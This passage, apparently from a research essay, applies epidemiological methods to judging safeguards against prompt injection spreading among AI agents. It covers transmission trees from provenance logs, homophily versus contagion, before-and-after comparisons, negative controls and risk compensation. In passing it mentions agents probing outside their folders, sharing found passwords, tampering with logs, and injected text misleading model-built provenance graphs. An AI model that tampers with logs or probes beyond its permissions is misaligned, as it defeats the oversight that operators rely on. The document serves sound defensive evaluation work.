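Jiang and Colditz estimate that if curiosity causes probing, preventing that curiosity would avert about a quarter of the probing (interval 5% to 38%). But an agent may both open extra files and look outside its folder because it is stuck, in which case blocking the extra files might not prevent any probing. They acknowledge that the data can't rule out such explanations.

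The analysis treats agents as independent of one another. If they shared a folder or a message board, several things would change:

- The standard errors would have to be clustered by group. In groups of ten agents, a correlation of just 0.1 between the agents' contributions to the estimate would widen the interval to roughly 0.9 to 4.5, which includes no association. If all 200 agents shared one board, the study would have a single independent group.
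- One agent's curiosity could lead others to probe, for example if it posted a password it had found. The comparison agents would then probe more often too, which could hide part of the effect.
- A hint on the board could make many agents both curious and likely to probe, creating an association even if curiosity had no effect.
- Preventing curiosity in one agent could prevent probing by others, so the estimate of one quarter would no longer describe the benefit of a rule that applied to everyone.

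An operator could follow agents with and without a filter in the same way, but has to count each agent as filtered only from the moment it gets the filter. Suppose 200 agents run for a month, and a fifth of the clean agents are compromised in each half. At the midpoint, the operator gives a useless filter to half the agents. Of the 100 agents due to get it, 20 are compromised and shut down before then, so 80 receive it, and 16 of those are compromised later. An evaluator who sorts agents by whether they ever had the filter finds that 16 of 80 filtered agents (20%) and 56 of 120 unfiltered agents (47%) were compromised. The difference arises only because an agent had to stay clean for two weeks to get the filter. Epidemiologists call this immortal-time bias. Jiang and Colditz avoid it by updating each agent's status as the work proceeds.

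### Tracing contacts through logs

For failures that spread, the most informative denominator is the number of agents exposed to a compromised one. To count them, the evaluator needs provenance records, such as the tags that taint tracing attaches to data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) uses the term "execution graph" for a record of what depended on what, and *Agent-Sentry* (2026) keeps one that covers every value an agent passes to a tool. Software can then trace any such value backwards and count how many consecutive untrusted sources it came through.

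The evaluator can reconstruct a transmission tree from these records. For each compromised agent, the evaluator dates the compromise, lists what the agent had read by then from agents already compromised, and links it to the most likely source. When an agent has read three poisoned files, the evaluator can give each a weight of one third, then check whether the conclusions change if the latest file gets all the weight.

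The evaluator then calculates the share of exposed readers that become compromised, separately for sources and readers with and without the safeguard. Invented results for a filter that works on both incoming and outgoing text might look like this:

| | Readers without the filter | Readers with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised source without the filter | 60 of 200 (30%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
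| Compromised source with the filter | 30 of 200 (15%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |

A filter on the reader cuts its risk by 60%, whichever source it reads. A filter on the source cuts the reader's risk by 50%, and filters on both cut it by 80%. Comparing incident rates alone would not separate these effects.

However, real data may not follow this pattern, because a filtered source appears in the table only if something got past its filter. If the filter works by recognising wordings, text that got past the source's filter will probably get past the reader's too. The last cell might then be 15% instead of 6%, and the reader's filter would appear to have no effect. The teams that install filters may also be more careful in other ways. And a reader may have picked up the failure from another reader of the same document, which makes the original source appear to have spread it to more agents than it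 did.

Errors in the records can also distort the tree. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes an auditing tool that follows content through tools and memory. On the paper's own benchmark of 400 scenarios, the tool found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. If a tool missed 6.5% of links independently, it would recover a complete four-hop chain only 76% of the time. A missing link makes one outbreak look like two, which adds a seed and lowers the estimated R.

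The injected text may also interfere with the reconstruction. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) warns that when a language model builds the graph from logs, it reads the attacker's text and can be manipulated into naming the wrong cause. Agents can also tamper with the logs, as some did during the Hugging Face attack. Records kept by the file store or the network are safer because the agents can't edit them.

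### Contagion, sorting and shared causes

A tree drawn from logs shows what each agent read before it failed, but the agent might have failed without reading it. Suppose half the agents browse the web and have a 40% risk of compromise, the other half don't browse and have a 5% risk, and each agent exchanges messages only with agents of its own kind. Even if compromise never spreads between agents, an agent whose contact is compromised has a 36% risk, compared with 19% if the contact is clean, because agents with compromised contacts are more likely to be ones that browse. Comparing browsing agents only with other browsing agents removes the difference.

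Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to form links. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that without strong assumptions, observational data can't separate contagion from homophily when an unrecorded trait influences both who links to whom and how they behave. Neither adjusting for past behaviour nor using the direction of links solves the problem. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence between individuals and found that when A followed B but not the reverse, B's behaviour still predicted A's better than A's predicted B's. Some researchers had taken that asymmetry as proof that B influences A. They also cite Manski (1993), who showed that the influence of a group's average behaviour on its members can't generally be identified without strong assumptions.

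Shalizi and Thomas identify two ways around this problem, which are to record every trait that drives behaviour or every trait that drives linking. Researchers can rarely do either for people. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) notes that the necessary data are expensive and that existing social-network datasets seldom contain them. Recording what drives linking looks more practical for agents, because a schedule or access list that the operator can record often determines which agents read each other's messages. This approach fails when agents choose what to read, as they did with the hidden message board in the Hugging Face case.

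The evaluator can also look at senders that could not have influenced the agent. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study that compared the suspected influencer with a third person who was just as similar to the subject but assumed to have no influence. For agents, the comparison could be a teammate with the same model and instructions whose message the agent received but never opened. If compromised senders predict the agent's failure equally well whether or not it opened their messages, similarity or a shared cause is a likelier explanation than influence.

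Failures with a shared cause can look like failures spreading quickly between agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes an injection campaign on the agent platform Moltbook that produced 1,018 posts in one minute and more than 800 others in bursts over the next three and a half hours. A chart of total posts would climb steeply, but a thousand posts in one minute seem more likely to have come from one party's script than from agents reading and repeating one another's messages.

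Sorting, where similar agents gather in the same place, can also look like influence. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 179,000 Moltbook agents over 100 days and studied 42 of the platform's forums in detail. Posts within a forum tended to become more alike relative to the platform as a whole, as they would if agents copied one another. But long-staying agents didn't change their language. Newcomers already resembled the forum, and agents that fitted in stayed longer. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) similarly found that Moltbook agents interacted without influencing one another.

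*MoltNet* (2026), by contrast, reports that hostility on Moltbook is contagious within a discussion, based on finding more conflict in later replies when a thread's early posts were hostile. But a provocative topic could cause both the early hostility and the later conflict. None of these studies measured compromises, and an injected instruction is designed to change its reader in a way that ordinary posts are not. The studies do show that agents in contact can become more alike for reasons other than influence.

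### Before and after

The simplest evaluation compares the number of incidents before and after a safeguard is installed. Suppose a company installs a filter against hidden instructions, and incidents caused by such instructions fall from 40 in the quarter before to 16 in the quarter after, a drop of 60%. The company can attribute the whole drop to the filter only if nothing else that affects these incidents changed.

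Attacks may have become rarer, and an outside measure would help to check this. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections. Repeating such a survey monthly would show whether attacks on the open web were declining, but not whether attackers had lost interest in this company.

Detection may have changed as well. If a filter halves the number of incidents but the monitoring installed with it finds 80% of them instead of 40%, the recorded number stays the same. The operator can prevent this by running the new monitoring before turning on the filter. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a shadow mode, in which a guardrail evaluates a sample of live traffic without affecting what users see. A few months in shadow mode would provide a count from before the change, made with the same detector as the count after it. But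 attacks that the detector can't recognise would be missing from both counts, so the detector shouldn't be the only source of incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

Reporting delays make incident counts for the most recent months too low. In the data on self-driving cars, the mean gap between an incident and its report was 170 days. Bouke describes an agent incident that happened on 18 June 2026, which the developer detected on 11 August and disclosed on 24 September. An evaluator who counted incidents at the end of June would have missed it. Evaluators should therefore either wait until most reports have arrived before counting incidents in the "after" period, or include in both periods only incidents detected within the same number of days of happening.

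Operators also tend to install safeguards after something has gone badly wrong. If large outbreaks hit one quarter in ten at random, the quarter after an outbreak will be free of one 90% of the time, even if the new safeguard has no effect. Because incidents come in clusters, comparing the quarters before and after installation can then show a very large apparent improvement.

### Adding a comparison group

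A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the change in a group that didn't get the safeguard from the change in the group that did. Suppose another division of the same size has no filter, and its incidents fall from 40 to 30 over the same two quarters. The estimated effect is (16 − 40) − (30 − 40) = −14. The filtered division had 14 fewer incidents than the 30 expected from the other division's trend, a reduction of 47%.

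This comparison assumes that both divisions would have followed the same trend without the filter, and that the filter didn't affect the second division. If the second division reads the first one's reports, the filter may have reduced incidents there too. In the extreme case, neither division would have improved without the filter, which prevented 24 incidents in the first division and 10 in the second. The analysis subtracts those 10 as if they were part of an unrelated trend.

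If attackers instead turn to the unfiltered division and its incidents rise from 40 to 50, the analysis will estimate that the filter prevented 34 incidents. If both divisions would otherwise have stayed at 40, the actual net reduction across the company is 14. Evaluators can check for spillover by grouping the comparison division's teams according to how much they read from the filtered division before the rollout. If teams with almost no contact improved as much as the others, a shared trend is a more plausible explanation than spillover.

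Outbreaks create another difficulty because they grow by multiplication. Suppose incidents double from 10 to 20 in the comparison group during an outbreak, and rise from 30 to 50 in the group with the filter. If both groups would have gained the same number of incidents without the filter, we would expect 40 in the filtered group, so the filter seems to have caused 10. If incidents would have doubled in both groups, we would expect 60, so the filter prevented 10. Assuming equal ratios makes more sense early in an outbreak, when each generation of incidents is a multiple of the last, but this also fails once few clean agents remain. Rolling out the filter in random order makes a shared trend more credible, though it doesn't stop spillover.

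### Incidents the safeguard cannot affect

When every agent has the filter, the operator can still compare different kinds of incident. A negative control is an outcome that the safeguard can't affect but that responds to the same outside changes. The filter in the example reads only text, so instructions hidden in images could serve as one. If incidents from images fell from 50 to 25 while those from text fell from 40 to 16, the calculation is:

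Ratio for text = 16/40 = 0.4

Ratio for images = 25/50 = 0.5

Adjusted ratio = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8

If both kinds of incident share the same trend, text incidents would have halved to 20 without the filter. The filter would then have prevented 4 of those 20, a reduction of 20% rather than 60%.

The adjustment also adds uncertainty, because it relies on four counts instead of two. If incidents occurred independently, the 95% interval would run from a 62% reduction to a 70% increase. It would be wider if incidents clustered in outbreaks. With counts this small, an operator can say that the 60% estimate is unreliable, but not that the true reduction is 20%.

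The result depends heavily on the choice of control. Mistakes that agents make without an attacker, such as deleting the wrong file, would reflect changes in workload and monitoring but not in the number of attacks. Image injections are more comparable to text injections because they reach agents through the same outside material. But attackers who find that hidden text no longer works may switch to images. Suppose image incidents would have fallen from 50 to 20 without the filter, but switching raised them to 25. The correct ratio for the trend is then 20/50 = 0.4, the same as for text, so the filter prevented no text incidents and the apparent 20% reduction comes entirely from the switch.

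### Operators who take more risk once protected

An operator who trusts a filter may give agents more freedom, a response researchers call risk compensation. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) recounts Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers became more aggressive after seatbelt laws, and later research that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to rougher play. Nobody seems to have measured how often operators of AI agents do this.

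*Using Non-Targeted HPV Infections in Studies with Risk Compensation* (Etiévant, 2026) examines what a negative control measures when behaviour changes after an intervention. Vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV) target only some strains of the virus, and the others spread by the same route. If vaccinated women took more sexual risks, they would get more infections with the untargeted strains. For each group of strains, the risk of infection in vaccinated women can be divided by the risk in unvaccinated women. Dividing the ratio for targeted strains by the ratio for untargeted strains removes the effects of behavioural differences from before and after vaccination, leaving the vaccine's immunological effect. This works only if behaviour changes the risk of infection by the same factor for both groups of strains.

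Applied to the filter, suppose it blocks 60% of text injections, operators respond by letting agents read 50% more outside material, and nothing else changes:

| | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text injections | 40 | 40 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 24 | 0.6 |
| Image injections | 50 | 50 × 1.5 = 75 | 1.5 |
| Total | 90 | 99 | 1.1 |

The adjusted ratio is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, which correctly shows that the filter blocks 60% of text injections if the amount of reading stays the same. But text injections fell by only 40%, and total incidents rose by 10%. A developer comparing filters may want the 60% figure, while the company needs to know that total incidents rose.

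An evaluator can't tell from incident counts alone whether the increase in image injections came from operators' behaviour or from more attacks. A randomised trial in which operators know who has the filter can help, because outside attack trends should affect both arms equally. If attackers haven't switched methods, extra image injections in the filtered groups then measure the operators' response. Etiévant suggests using untargeted HPV strains in the same way.

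Operators may change their behaviour only slightly in response to the filter. Etiévant notes that the evidence suggests limited changes in sexual behaviour after HPV vaccination. Operators' behaviour is also easier to observe directly than sexual behaviour, since software can record how much outside material each agent reads, what permissions it has and how often a person reviews its actions. Recording should start before the filter is installed. The evaluator should not adjust for later changes in operators' behaviour when estimating the filter's total effect, because they are part of that effect.
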